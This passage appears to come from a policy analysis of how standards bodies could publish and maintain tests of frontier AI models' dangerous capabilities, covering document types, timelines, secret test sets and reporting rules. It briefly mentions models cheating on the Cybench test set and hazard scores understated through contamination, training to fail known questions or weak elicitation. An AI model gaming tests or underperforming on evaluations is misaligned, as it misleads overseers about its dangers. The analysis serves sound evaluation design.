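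A standard could specify how far the longest tasks must exceed what current models can do, instead of listing the tasks. A rule that the longest tasks must be eight times the best current time horizon would keep a task set useful for a year when horizons double every four months, or for about 20 months when they double every 207 days. The rule wouldn't need updating, but following it would take more and more work. With a horizon of 16 hours, evaluators would need 128-hour tasks, and having three experts attempt each one as a human baseline would take almost ten working weeks of expert time per task. A committee can ask ISO and IEC to appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes. Such an agency might share this work among laboratories, but it would have to work much faster than the committee that created it.

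Outdated elicitation is the most dangerous of the three because the results do not reveal it. Suppose a committee starts a project in 2026 and publishes the standard in 2029, and an evaluator then uses the tasks and methods of 2026. If the model solves all 200 tasks, everyone can tell that they are too easy. But if the elicitation is too weak, a dangerous model may fail all 200 and get the same result as a safe one, even when the evaluator has a qualified team, keeps a complete record and reports a correct confidence interval.

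## Faster kinds of standards document and what each gives up

Standards bodies publish several kinds of document that can come out sooner than a full standard. A committee can use one of these if it fears its test would otherwise be out of date by publication. Some need fewer votes or a smaller majority, some need agreement only among the people who attend a workshop, and some start from a text that another organisation has already finished.

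### Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications

ISO and IEC use the Technical Specification for subjects that are still under development. The rules in force since October 2026 allow it to contain requirements, as a full standard can. Once the committee has approved the project, the document needs only a working draft and one eight-week ballot, in which two-thirds of the participating members who vote must be in favour. Consultation on a committee draft is optional, and there is no enquiry vote open to every national body, so countries that have not joined the committee get no vote.

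A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is meant for urgent market needs and can be approved by a simple majority of the participating members who vote. The committee can write it as a forerunner to a full standard, or take a document that an outside organisation has already published. If the document comes from outside, the chair can start the eight-week ballot without asking the committee.

If 30 participating members vote and no other country does, 16 votes in favour are enough for a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) and 20 for a Technical Specification. A full standard needs 23, because no more than a quarter of the votes can be against it.

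SC 42 could therefore turn the government institutes' guidance on automated tests into a PAS within a few months if the institutes agreed, even with almost half of the voting countries opposed. The rules also allow competing PAS documents on the same subject, and Technical Specifications that offer different technical solutions, so two laboratories could each follow an ISO/IEC document on cyber tests and get results that nobody can compare. That would defeat much of the purpose of a standard, but allowing several methods may be better than choosing one before anyone knows which works.

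A Technical Specification has no maximum lifespan, but ISO and IEC automatically withdraw a PAS after six years at most unless a committee converts it into another kind of document. This time limit is an advantage for hazard tests, because an outdated PAS lapses without anyone having to act.

A Technical Report is also quick to produce, but it can't contain requirements or even recommendations. JTC 21 chose this format for its overview of the AI Act standards because it is quick, according to the proposal that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment. A report could describe how evaluators test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but nobody could conform to it.

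### Workshop agreements

ISO and IEC hold no national vote on the text of an International Workshop Agreement (IWA). Their technical management board approves the proposal, and the organisers announce the workshop at least 90 days ahead. Any organisation can register, even if its national standards body has not appointed it. The chair decides when the participants have reached consensus, using the same definition as in an ordinary committee. ISO and IEC then publish the result without further approval, unless an affected party appeals within eight weeks of the workshop. The appellant can argue, for example, that the document is not in the best interests of safety.

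The notice and appeal periods add up to about 21 weeks, and a subject that needs several meetings will take longer. An IWA comes up for review after three years and can last at most six.

A workshop would suit frontier evaluators in one respect, because most of its participants could be people who have run tests like the cyber test in the earlier example. Only four of the sixty experts drafting that test worked at companies that train frontier models. But people with this experience often work for the companies whose models would be tested. The organisers must try to balance interests and can limit how many people one company sends, though the only firm requirement for an international result is that participants come from more than one country.

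The European equivalent is the CEN-CENELEC Workshop Agreement (CWA). CEN-CENELEC (2024) reported around 400 of these over two decades, and the workshops are open to participants from outside Europe. The older rules, in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2020), allowed an agreement to consist of computer code instead of text. Code would be useful for automated tests because it would fix many details that two laboratories could read differently in prose. Under CEN's procedure, a CWA is valid for three years before its first review. A course table from Standard Norge (2020), the Norwegian standards body, lists one permitted extension of another three years.

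A CEN or CENELEC workshop agreement (CWA) probably can't be used for hazard tests, though. Under the 2020 rules, a CWA "is not designed to support European legislative requirements". Those rules let CEN workshops deal with safety only after a 60-day public comment period, and barred CENELEC workshops from dealing with it at all. KAN's *Revised CEN-CENELEC guide on workshop agreements* welcomes a stricter version, which excludes safety, health and matters governed by European legislation from all these workshops. KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standards work, had campaigned for the change. A test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents is about safety, and the AI Act already requires providers to evaluate such risks. A workshop could perhaps still agree on something narrower, such as a file format for test logs.

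European legislators can give legal effect to a quickly produced document such as a CWA. MDWiki's *CEN Workshop Agreement* records that in July 2003 the Commission recognised three CWAs on electronic signatures, so products that followed them were presumed to comply with the directive on that subject. In the AI Act, legislators instead gave legal effect to harmonised standards and common specifications.

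### Adopting a document from outside

JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, has long had a route for turning an outside organisation's specification into a full international standard. In 1999 it set a target of eleven months for this route (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 1999). By 2023 the route required a three-month ballot and about eight weeks of processing, compared with 24 to 36 months for an ordinary project, according to the Linux Foundation webinar *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023).

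The time saved came partly from not reopening the text. According to a July 2023 message on a mailing list of OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, the formal ballot on one of its security specifications would go to the whole of JTC 1 instead of the committee's cybersecurity experts, who would see only an advance copy. OASIS would consider small corrections but would not accept substantive technical changes, because it had already approved the work.

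In October 2026 the single rulebook replaced JTC 1's own supplement, as ISO/IEC had announced, and the rulebook's general adoption procedure appears to replace the old route. The relevant committee first votes for four weeks on whether to start, which should give the specialists an earlier say. All national bodies then vote for 12 weeks. With up to six weeks for publication, adoption could take about 22 weeks. If comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption stops, and the document can go through the ordinary stages only if its owner has left that option open.

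Any participating member of a committee can propose an existing document, with its owner's consent. Once NIST finalizes its benchmark practices, AI 800-2, the American member of SC 42 could propose them. Other countries would have to accept or reject the document as written. A country that liked it but wanted a minimum number of repeated runs, as the Princeton researchers proposed, would have to vote against it or wait for the next edition.

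### NIST's zero drafts

A zero draft leaves more room for such changes. NIST staff write a first version of a possible standard, collect public comments on it and offer the result to a standards body, whose members can rewrite it. The testing and evaluation project began with an outline, which NIST opened for comment in 2025. Someone still has to turn an outline into a full text before a committee can vote on it. Under the ordinary ISO/IEC procedure, a finished zero draft would then go through every stage.

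Even so, a good zero draft could save a lot of time. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 took five years and very little of that was voting, so most of the possible savings are in the writing. How much a zero draft saves depends on whether other countries want to keep it. They have a reason to read an American draft with some suspicion, because the NIST centre that tests frontier models has a mandate to ensure American dominance of international standards.

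| Document | Who approves it | Time under the rules | How long it lasts | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | Two-thirds of participating members who vote | One 8-week ballot after the proposal and drafting | First review within 5 years, no upper limit | Only if a European Standard takes it over |
| ISO/IEC PAS | A simple majority of participating members who vote | One 8-week ballot, with little or no drafting if the text exists | 6 years at most | Only if a European Standard takes it over |
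| International Workshop Agreement | Workshop participants | About 21 weeks for notice and appeals | 6 years at most | Only if a European Standard takes it over |
| CEN-CENELEC Workshop Agreement | Workshop participants | No fixed total | 3 years, with one extension of 3 | No, and the rules exclude matters that EU law governs |
| Outside document adopted as a full standard | The committee, then all national bodies | About 22 weeks | As for any full standard | Only if a European Standard takes it over |
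| ETSI Technical Specification | An ETSI technical committee | No fixed total | Until ETSI replaces or withdraws it | Only if it becomes a European Standard |
| NIST zero draft | NIST releases it, and a standards body decides what to do with it | No fixed total | Until a standards body takes it up or NIST drops it | No |

Becoming a European Standard is necessary for the presumption but not sufficient. The Commission must also have requested the standard and cited it.

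### From TS 104 223 to EN 304 223

ETSI turned its AI security specification into a European Standard in under a year. It published the specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and the standard, EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026.

Both versions have the same basic structure of 13 principles, which follow an AI system through design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The biggest change was who approved them. An ETSI technical committee can approve a specification by itself, but national standards organisations voted on EN 304 223. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), this vote gives the standard more weight than the specification.

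Developers could use the first version while the countries considered the second, so the formal vote delayed them very little. The same sequence would work for parts of a hazard evaluation that change slowly, such as the rules on records and scoring.

It is less encouraging for the tests themselves, because EN 304 223 consists of general principles and requirements for protecting AI systems against attacks such as data poisoning. Those principles would still apply after nine months of progress in frontier models, but a set of cyber tasks could become too easy in that time. ETSI has also left much of the detail on generative AI, including deepfakes and misinformation, to a separate Technical Report, TR 104 159.

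The new status did not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and that request covers only high-risk systems. A frontier developer that followed EN 304 223 would have good evidence of its security work but no special legal protection under Article 55.

### The October 2025 measures

To save time, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure for full European Standards rather than choosing a quicker kind of document. Meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group from experts who were already active. The group was to finish six of the most delayed drafts for the AI Act and then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.

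Each draft would still go to public enquiry, in which every national member can vote and comment. Normally the drafters then deal with the comments, and the members vote again on the final text. Under the October measures, CEN and CENELEC skip this second, formal vote and publish if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version, which it begins preparing immediately after publication.

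An expert left out of the drafting group could object that a few people had taken over the whole committee's work. The working groups see the text before the enquiry, but only when it is nearly finished and its basic approach is difficult to change.

A more serious objection is that errors raised in members' comments can remain in the published standard. Suppose the Danish member points out during the enquiry that a formula in a draft on accuracy overstates how well a system performs. In the ordinary procedure, the drafters could correct the formula before the final vote. Under the October measures, the error goes into the published standard if the enquiry result is positive. The Danish member could vote against the whole draft, but would need enough other members to do the same to block it.

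CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they were responding to the urgent need for standards that companies can use to comply with the AI Act. They said the drafting group would keep the process open, since the working groups could comment and all national members and stakeholders could still take part in the enquiry. They had also consulted the organisations that EU standards law recognises as representing groups such as consumers and small businesses.

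This answers the complaint about openness better than the one about errors. Everyone can still comment, but after a positive enquiry the comments don't affect the first version that companies use. The promised quick second version would only partly help, because the Commission would have to assess and cite it separately. The Commission could also refuse to cite a first version with a serious error, and CEN and CENELEC would then lose the time they had saved.

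Skipping the second vote is therefore easier to defend than postponing the corrections. Postponement would set a bad precedent for hazard tests. If an evaluator shows during the enquiry that a prescribed test misses a dangerous ability, publishing the test unchanged would falsely reassure developers until the second version appeared. The drafters could avoid this by correcting errors that make a test unsafe before publication and leaving other corrections for the second version.

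### A test that changes twice a year

A committee could hardly revise a hazard test every six months if the test were a full standard. A revision needs no new proposal vote, but the consultation and the two remaining votes take up all 26 weeks at their default lengths, which leaves no time for writing.

A Technical Specification could just about be published within 26 weeks. The ballot takes eight weeks, which leaves 18 for writing, processing and publication. If the text needs technical changes after the ballot, the committee must hold another one, which leaves only ten weeks for everything else. The secretariat alone may take up to 16 weeks to send an approved text for publication. A PAS has the same eight-week ballot and also needs a second one after any change that isn't purely editorial. Adopting an outside document takes about 22 weeks, and if the outside organisation keeps control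 of revisions, each new version has to go through adoption again.

ISO and IEC have one procedure that they designed for frequent changes. They can publish a standard as a database, to which people propose changes entry by entry. At the default lengths, a change goes through these steps:

1. Up to four weeks to check and complete the proposal.
2. Eight weeks for experts to comment.
3. Up to four weeks to revise it.
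4. Six weeks for national bodies to vote.
5. Up to four weeks to report the result, and about two to prepare the entry for publication.

This adds up to about 28 weeks, or 24 if the result is available immediately. The experts' comment period can be as short as four weeks, so most changes would be finished within half a year. Several changes can also be processed at the same time, and the database has no formal period when it is meant to stay unchanged.

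The procedure suits a register of technical definitions better than a set of hazard tests. An entry could give the name, version and status of a cyber range, but national bodies would have to vote on each range, and many of these bodies have nobody who has run one.

The remaining option is a maintenance agency. The technical management board appoints the agency and approves its rules, and the agency can update the document only if the board specifically authorises it. With that authority, a group of laboratories could replace a test without a new vote by the countries.

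For a test that changes twice a year, the best arrangement would probably be a Technical Specification that stays unchanged for several years and refers to a list of tests that such an agency maintains. The specification would set rules for model versions, attempts, records and statistics. It would also state what the agency must establish before it lists a test, for example that two laboratories have obtained similar results with it and that the best current models don't already solve nearly all of it.

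The agency should list elicitation methods as well as tasks. If researchers publish software that doubles models' success rate on cyber ranges, the agency could make it the new minimum at the next update. The agency would also need an emergency procedure, since six months is a long time to keep a method evaluators know is inadequate.

This gives the agency most of the power over the outcome. The countries would agree on how to count attempts, but a small group would decide which dangers a developer has to test for and how thoroughly. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each change, and letting the committee overrule it, would reduce this problem without bringing back a vote on every test.

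### The legal difficulty with undated references

A standard can refer to another document with a dated or an undated reference. A dated reference specifies one edition, and later editions don't count until the committee changes the standard. An undated reference means the latest edition at the time someone uses the standard. The arrangement with a separate list works best with an undated reference, because the agency can then update the list without the committee having to change the standard.

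This is a problem if the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity, because the Commission cites a particular edition. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. An undated reference would let whoever maintains the list change the content of that law.

Suppose the Commission cites such a standard in January, and in July the agency replaces a difficult cyber range with one that turns out to be too easy. If a provider that uses the new range still gets the presumption, a private group has lowered a legal requirement without the Commission assessing the change. If the provider doesn't get it, nobody can tell from the citation what a provider has to do. The same problem arises when the agency makes a test harder, but then the providers will be the ones who complain.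 A member state that disliked the change could formally object to the standard, but the text would still be exactly what the Commission had approved.

A provider might start testing in June with the old list and release its model in August. The standard would have to state which list applies, for example the one in force when testing began, and how long the results remain valid.

Dated references avoid the legal objection but bring back the delay, because each new list would need a new edition of the standard with its own citation. If every citation took three months, as it did for EN 18286, a list that was current for six months would give a presumption of conformity for only the last three. During the first three, providers could still rely on the previous list. This assumes that the standards bodies could produce two new editions a year.

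The Commission could instead limit what the presumption covers. The annex to the standard could state that the presumption covers the rules on records, attempts and statistics, but not the choice of tests or elicitation methods. Providers could then use the latest list as evidence that they had chosen well, and the AI Office could disagree without having to rebut a presumption. Providers would lose legal certainty where they most want it, but a guarantee there would be unsafe because it would protect a provider that used a listed test after better methods were widely known.

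Evaluators can still use such a list now. The Code of Practice requires signatories to show that their evaluations are at least state of the art, and a list that independent laboratories had updated within the past six months would be useful evidence of that. The AI Office could also stop accepting a test as soon as someone showed that it missed a dangerous ability.

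## Open standards for weapons-relevant evaluations

Publishing tests that measure whether a model helps with chemical, biological or cyber attacks may itself do harm, whereas a maintenance agency could publish an updated list of coding tests with little concern. Drafts of an ISO/IEC standard reach experts from dozens of countries, and anyone can buy the finished text. A complete test method would include the questions and the marking scheme, which would give readers correct answers to hard questions about weapons. Publication could also put the questions into the training data for developers' next models.

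### The argument that no open method is possible

These difficulties suggest a general argument:

1. A test method is reproducible only if it specifies the questions or tasks and how to score them.
2. In weapons-relevant fields, it is dangerous to publish those questions and scoring rules.
3. Published questions also get into training data, after which they no longer measure what they used to.
4. So nobody can write an open test-method standard for these fields.

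The first premise depends on what "reproducible" means. It could mean that a second laboratory can repeat the test with the same questions, or that it can reach the same finding about the model with different questions of the same kind. The laboratory needs the original questions only in the first case. Similarly, laboratories measure lead in drinking water by applying a standard written procedure to their own samples, and they check their equipment against a reference sample whose lead content they know.

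Using different questions costs some precision. Suppose two laboratories each draw *n* questions at random from the same population and ask each question once. If the model answers a share *p* of that population correctly, the two scores will, 95 per cent of the time, differ by less than about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 70 per cent, this is 13 percentage points if each set has 100 questions and 4 points if each has 1,000. The two sets would also have to be equally hard on average, which is difficult to guarantee with a written specification.

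Having the questions isn't enough to repeat a test exactly, either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposal for how developers should report these tests, notes that even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders replicate the results, because the developer may have used a private version of the model or private software around it.

The second premise is true of some tests and false of others. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft also known as NIST AI 800-1, distinguishes five ways in which a test can relate to the misuse it is about:

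- it closely matches the misuse;
- it is a safe proxy, such as making a harmless virus with similar technical properties to a dangerous one;
- it covers one step of the misuse;
- it needs similar skills;
- it is simply easier than the misuse, so that failing it is reassuring.

Evaluators can publish many tests of the last two kinds. ProtocolQA, a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks about laboratory protocols. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. The safest tests to publish also tend to be the least informative. NIST warned in January 2025 that the easier tasks were often of limited use because the best models matched human experts on them.

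Using a safe proxy also requires explaining why success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, and a convincing explanation may reveal more than the task itself. NIST advises organisations to consider how someone could combine several pieces of information that are each harmless on their own.

Offensive cyber tests vary in how dangerous they are to publish. An attacker would learn little from a capture-the-flag exercise on an invented network, and Cybench, the test set on which CAISI found models cheating, is already public. A test built on an unpatched flaw in real hospital software would be dangerous to publish, but only until the hospitals had installed a patch. The premise that publication is dangerous therefore holds for tests that closely match real threats and for many marking schemes, but much less for the other material that evaluators use.

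### Contamination can lower a hazard score

The third premise is right that published questions get into training data, but the effect on a hazard score could go either way. Suppose a model would answer half of a set of new questions correctly, and a share *c* of the questions has leaked. If the model has memorised the leaked answers, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5

which is 65 per cent when *c* is 30 per cent. If the developer has instead trained the model to fail the leaked questions, only the second term remains and the score is 35 per cent.

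People who run ordinary benchmarks mostly worry about scores that overstate a model's abilities. In a hazard test, overstating them may lead to unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and annoy legitimate users, but understating them could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A test can understate a model's abilities even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. The developer might train the model to refuse a public list of dangerous questions as a safeguard, and an evaluator who later used the same list would learn very little about how the model answers other questions.

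Keeping the questions secret only partly solves the problem. NIST recommends avoiding overlap between training and test data and measuring any that remains. When the questions are secret, the developer has the training data and the laboratory has the questions, so neither can check for overlap alone. If the laboratory sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could also record them. A set of questions can stay secret through repeated use only if the developer hands over the model or credibly promises not to keep the questions.

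The argument therefore shows only that nobody can safely publish a complete test that closely matches a weapons task and expect it to remain valid, which is narrower than its stated conclusion. A committee could still publish the procedure for building, running and scoring such a test without including the questions.

### The draft guidance in NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 goes some way towards such a procedure, but it has never got beyond a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, as the NIST centre was then called, issued the second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. The document was still on NIST's list of current drafts in March 2026, but that list also has drafts from 2019, so it isn't much evidence that anyone is working on them. Later that month, a presentation by NIST (2026) named AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 as its guidelines for AI evaluation and left out 800-1. NIST's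 AI news page doesn't list a final version either. The draft rests partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. It is best read as voluntary advice that NIST seems to have set aside.

The draft's advice is still useful, partly because separate appendices cover chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. If an attacker could put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the result. They can begin with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger. If test results conflict, the draft favours caution.

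For studies of human uplift, the draft recommends recruiting enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and looking closely at those who do best, because an average can hide the danger. If a model helps 2 of 50 beginners complete a difficult laboratory procedure and does nothing for the other 48, the average gain is small even though two people can now do a procedure they couldn't do before.

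One piece of the draft's advice is less convincing. In its example, a developer knows that laboratory studies found that an existing model, A, gave worrying uplift for making viruses. The developer's own model, B, scores significantly lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so the developer might conclude that the risk from B is manageable. But B could be less helpful than A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be much more reassuring if the studies had found that A gave no worrying uplift.

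NIST recommends a methodological description of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it", along with a representative subset of the data. Organisations can limit who receives sensitive documentation, for example to national security authorities. For chemical and biological risks the draft suggests where the line might run:

| May be useful to share publicly | May be suitable only for a limited group |
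|---|---|
| The general framework for building threat scenarios | Detailed scenarios |
| Broad categories of attacker | Risk estimates for particular scenarios |
| The factors used to decide which scenarios matter most | New routes to harm found during the assessment |
| How the organisation chose its expert panel | Details of how to obtain or use an agent, and information about specific pathogens |

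The document contains no test questions, no marking scheme and no score at which a model counts as dangerous, so two laboratories could follow all of it and still use entirely different questions and a different threshold. NIST says its zero draft on AI testing will also provide a general framework rather than focus on specific testing methods.

### The Frontier Model Forum and STREAM

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published several technical reports on frontier evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues cite its taxonomy of tests for biological risks, its advice on what to disclose, and its work on how strong the evidence from different evaluations is. The taxonomy helps an evaluator choose between, say, a question set and a study with human participants, and the advice on disclosure helps them decide what to leave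 out of a report, but neither specifies how to carry out a particular test. The Forum's members also make the models under test, so they have an interest in keeping the choice of test to themselves, though they have sound security reasons for withholding details.

STREAM, from August 2025, covers only the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Its full name is a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, but no recognised body has approved it, so it isn't a standard in the formal sense. Its writers came from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version deals with benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

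- the threat that the test is about, and what result would show that a model has or lacks the ability;
- how the evaluators built and marked the test;
- the model version, the safeguards that were on, and the elicitation;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible;
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

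A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. *STREAM* also includes example answers, and its example test question shows how little a developer has to reveal. Black bars cover the pathogen, the property in question and nearly all of the answer, but a reader can still tell that the question calls for a long technical protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test. A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen.

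The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet all of them even if the test it describes is badly flawed, as long as outside experts could see the flaws from reading it.

Suppose a developer decides in advance that a score below 60 per cent rules out a dangerous ability, and then reports a score of 55 per cent. Under STREAM, the developer must also report the number of questions and the uncertainty. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 45 to 64 per cent, so readers can see that the model may well be above the threshold, which they couldn't tell from the headline score alone.

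*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to three frontier model reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM came out. According to the paper, several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as the government institutes. For these developers, part of following STREAM would be getting one of those organisations to say publicly what it had seen.

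### Three designs

These documents, and NIST's new testing programme, suggest three ways to build a standard for weapons-relevant tests.

| Design | What everyone can read | Who can check the result | What everyone else takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open method with restricted annexes | The procedure, the statistics and the reporting rules | Laboratories that hold the annexes, by repeating the test | That the hidden questions fit the public description, and that these laboratories are competent and independent |
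| Sealed test set at a designated laboratory | The score, its uncertainty and a general description of the task | The laboratory, and whoever supplied the questions can check those | The marking, the elicitation and the relevance of the questions |
| Reporting only | The developer's account, without the sensitive parts | Nobody outside, unless the developer gives someone access | That the developer ran the test as it describes |

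#### An open method with restricted annexes

In this design, the public text would specify who may write the questions, how many there must be, how they are divided among the stages of an attack, how independent experts check the answers and how the laboratory computes the score. The annexes would contain the questions, the marking scheme and the reasons to think the test tracks a real danger. NIST's division between what to publish and what to restrict would be a reasonable starting point.

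Restricted annexes are awkward under the ISO/IEC procedure because national bodies vote on the whole text, and some of them represent governments that would never show one another such material. A country could reasonably refuse to vote for an annex that its experts can't read. It would be easier to keep the test questions out of the standard and have them held by laboratories that meet criteria in the public text. Countries could then agree on the criteria without seeing the questions.

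Giving more laboratories access makes a result easier to check but a leak more likely. If each laboratory has an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with three laboratories and about 33 per cent with twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰). The 2 per cent is illustrative, and the real figure would depend on the laboratories' security. But secrecy would be very hard to maintain if every country that takes part in SC 42 had access.

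#### A sealed test set at a designated laboratory

NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026, for subjects unrelated to weapons. Under its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), people give NIST an original dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that nobody can train on the data. The road map from NIST (2026) describes the agency as a neutral third party. AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds.

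The first three subjects are quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme is voluntary and will first focus on models that handle both images and text. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", sensitive material below the level of a state secret. The agency also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

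A weapons version would need several changes. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with the name and score of each model. This is harmless for quantum dots, but attackers could use a public ranking of models by their knowledge of biological weapons to choose one. The laboratory could publish only whether a model had crossed a threshold, or delay publication until the model's safeguards had passed their own test.

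Security would have to be stricter too. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST, so the most sensitive questions would have to stay with another agency. There is already a structure for this in TRAINS, a taskforce that CAISI, as it then was, set up and chaired. Its members in March 2026 included the departments for defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The centre also had agreements with organisations such as SecureBio, RAND and METR, and NIST says such agreements provide access to private benchmarks, among other benefits. American weapons-relevant testing therefore already resembles the sealed design in some ways, but it has no published standard for how the laboratory should work.

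The laboratory would also have to limit repeated submissions. Suppose a developer submits ten equally capable versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The lowest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 8 percentage points below the true rate by chance, and the developer could choose to release that version.

Outsiders can check a sealed laboratory only indirectly. Before testing begins, the laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. An auditor could later use it to confirm that every model had faced the same questions. Checking whether the questions were good would still require outside specialists to inspect a sample under security rules, or a second laboratory to build its own set and see whether it ranked the models in the same order.

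Relying on a single government laboratory is also politically risky, as the halt to CAISI's published assessments showed. A foreign developer might doubt the laboratory's neutrality, and others would have no results if it stopped work.

#### Reporting only

A reporting standard is the easiest of the three for a committee to write, because it contains no hazardous material and most of it would go out of date slowly. The committee could start from STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues think its criteria would be relatively simple to extend to cyber capabilities, although studies of human uplift and red teaming need additional criteria.

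A reporting standard gives the weakest assurance, because each developer still chooses and marks its own test. An outsider can find faults in the report but can't check whether it is true. Third-party confirmation helps, but how much depends on what the third party did. An institute that has only read the withheld questions can confirm that they exist and look relevant, while one that has rerun the test can confirm the score. A standard should require the report to state which check was done, since readers could easily mistake a review of the questions for confirmation of the score.

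In Europe, the AI Office could read the withheld parts, because signatories of the Code of Practice already send it their evaluation reports with random samples of inputs and outputs. The public would get the shorter version. The Office would need secure storage for the withheld parts and staff who can judge a virology question.

These designs can be combined. A committee could begin with the reporting rules, then add public criteria for laboratories that hold sealed questions, without ever needing to handle the questions itself.

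### When the developer disputes the score

Suppose a laboratory tests a new model on 200 secret questions and reports that it answered 55 per cent correctly, which is above the threshold for extra safeguards. The developer replies that it tested the model on 200 questions of its own on the same subject, and the model answered only 40 per cent correctly. Neither will show its questions to the other.

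Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because its 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points. The laboratory's questions may be easier, or its elicitation may be better. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse questions like those in its own test.

The laboratory and the developer could both use identical prompts and tools to test a public model released before either question set existed. If this model also scores about 15 points higher on the laboratory's questions, those questions are probably easier and the developer has a point. If it scores about the same on both sets, the cause is more likely to be elicitation or training, and the laboratory's warning stands. They need to exchange only the set-up and the scores. A few hundred questions would give only a rough answer, but asking each one several times would make it somewhat more precise.

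With restricted annexes, a third laboratory could settle the dispute more directly by running both sets of questions on the new model, if the developer agreed to share its set. Under a reporting-only standard, the dispute would probably never arise, because the developer would publish its score of 40 per cent with all the required details and there would be no second score to compare it with.

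## Who takes part, and who can see the drafts

Even if a committee never handles the secret questions in a weapons-relevant test, it decides which laboratories may hold them, how hard those laboratories must search and what they publish. So it matters who sits on the committee and whether anyone outside can check its work.

### Seats, votes and pay

An engineer at a frontier developer, a trade unionist or a virologist can join SC 42 or JTC 21 only if a national standards body appoints them. They can then help write the text, but the national bodies cast the votes. The United States, home to most frontier developers, has one vote in SC 42, the same as a country with no such developers.

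JTC 21 also admits people who have no vote. The European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman lists seven Commission officials among them, five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. It also lists four organisations that EU standards law recognises as representing wider interests: ANEC (consumers), ETUC (trade unions), ECOS (the environment) and SBS (small businesses). These organisations influence the standards through the drafting. SBS runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, including EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

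The committees don't pay experts for their time, so employers usually do. Someone who gives a day a week to a three-year project gives up about 130 working days. A large technology company can easily afford that, but a university department may question why it should pay a virologist to work on definitions. The EU covers some of the cost for the four organisations. Its average annual grants are €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, but these have to cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for the organisations to contribute.

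### Does industry dominate JTC 21?

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, describes independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded in European AI standardisation. The group accuses companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and Oracle of promoting permissive standards that could hollow out the AI Act. The study draws on interviews with more than ten people active in this standardisation work, an analysis of social media, and public documents.

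Outsiders have to use methods such as interviews and social media searches because JTC 21 doesn't publish its experts' employers. But about ten interviews can't establish the make-up of a whole committee, and social media searches find only the members who mention their role. If company employees advertise their committee work more than civil servants do, a count based on posts would overstate industry's share.

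The Commission disputes the claim. It cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. CEN and CENELEC's contribution, annexed to the Commission's reply, gives no breakdown by sector. It sets out their rules and lists extra efforts to inform the public, such as a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

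The questionnaire is also inconclusive. Its full results are on a platform that requires a personal login, and they cover only the people who responded. It is unclear whether "independents" include consultants whose clients are technology companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

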